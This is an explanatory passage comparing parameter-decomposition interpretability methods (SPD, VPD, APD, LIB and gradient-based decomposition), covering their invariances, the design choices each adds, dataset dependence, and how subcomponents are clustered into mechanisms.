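In principle, SPD and VPD are unaffected by any invertible mixing of a layer's activations that preserves the network's function. Each subcomponent still reads from one direction and writes to one direction after the change, and the methods score it by its effect on the outputs. An exact decomposition of one version of the network therefore gives an equally good decomposition of the other. The search for a decomposition can still depend on the choice of axes if it uses an optimizer such as Adam.

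APD depends more on these choices. It measures simplicity by the singular values of each component's weights, which change under rescaling but not under rotation. Braun and colleagues point out that it also depends on how the network divides its computation into layers. A mechanism spread over several layers may count as more complicated than an equivalent one in a single layer.

| Method | Changes it ignores | Choices it adds |
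|---|---|---|
| Information from setting units | Reordering, rescaling | Which values to set, how to bin activations, how to treat small groups |
| LIB | Reordering, rescaling, rotation, copying | Which layers to include, ε, cluster size setting |
| APD | Reordering, rotation | Number of components, how many to keep, balance between requirements |
| SPD and VPD | Reordering, rescaling, rotation, copying, if the parts add up exactly | Balance between requirements, how to choose removals |

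All four also depend on the dataset. In the two-track example, the division into components worked because x1 and x2 were never non-zero together. If both were always non-zero, the network would need both components on every input, and many other divisions would do equally well. According to a comment on the announcement of VPD, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, circuits are much harder to separate when they are active almost all the time. Even for less active circuits, the commenter did not know whether VPD could currently separate two that are both active on a certain share of the tokens, though in theory it should.

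Components can also be defined using gradients. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which looks for directions in parameter space that reconstruct the gradients for individual inputs, instead of parts that add up to the weights. Defining the components therefore still involves a choice between weights and gradients.

Clustering is still needed, because a subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix and a mechanism may use several. Bushnaq and colleagues could group the subcomponents in their small networks by hand because they already knew which ones belonged together. For the language model, they introduced an algorithm that searches for the grouping with the shortest description, but they rarely used it because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own.

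Clustering again requires a measure of how closely two parts belong together. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner changed only this measure and kept the decomposition fixed. Coactivation, which links subcomponents that are important on the same inputs, recovered the known mechanisms of small networks better than similarity between output gradients did, although Mayner had predicted the opposite. Mayner also used coactivation for the 67-million-parameter language model, which has no known mechanisms to check the grouping against.
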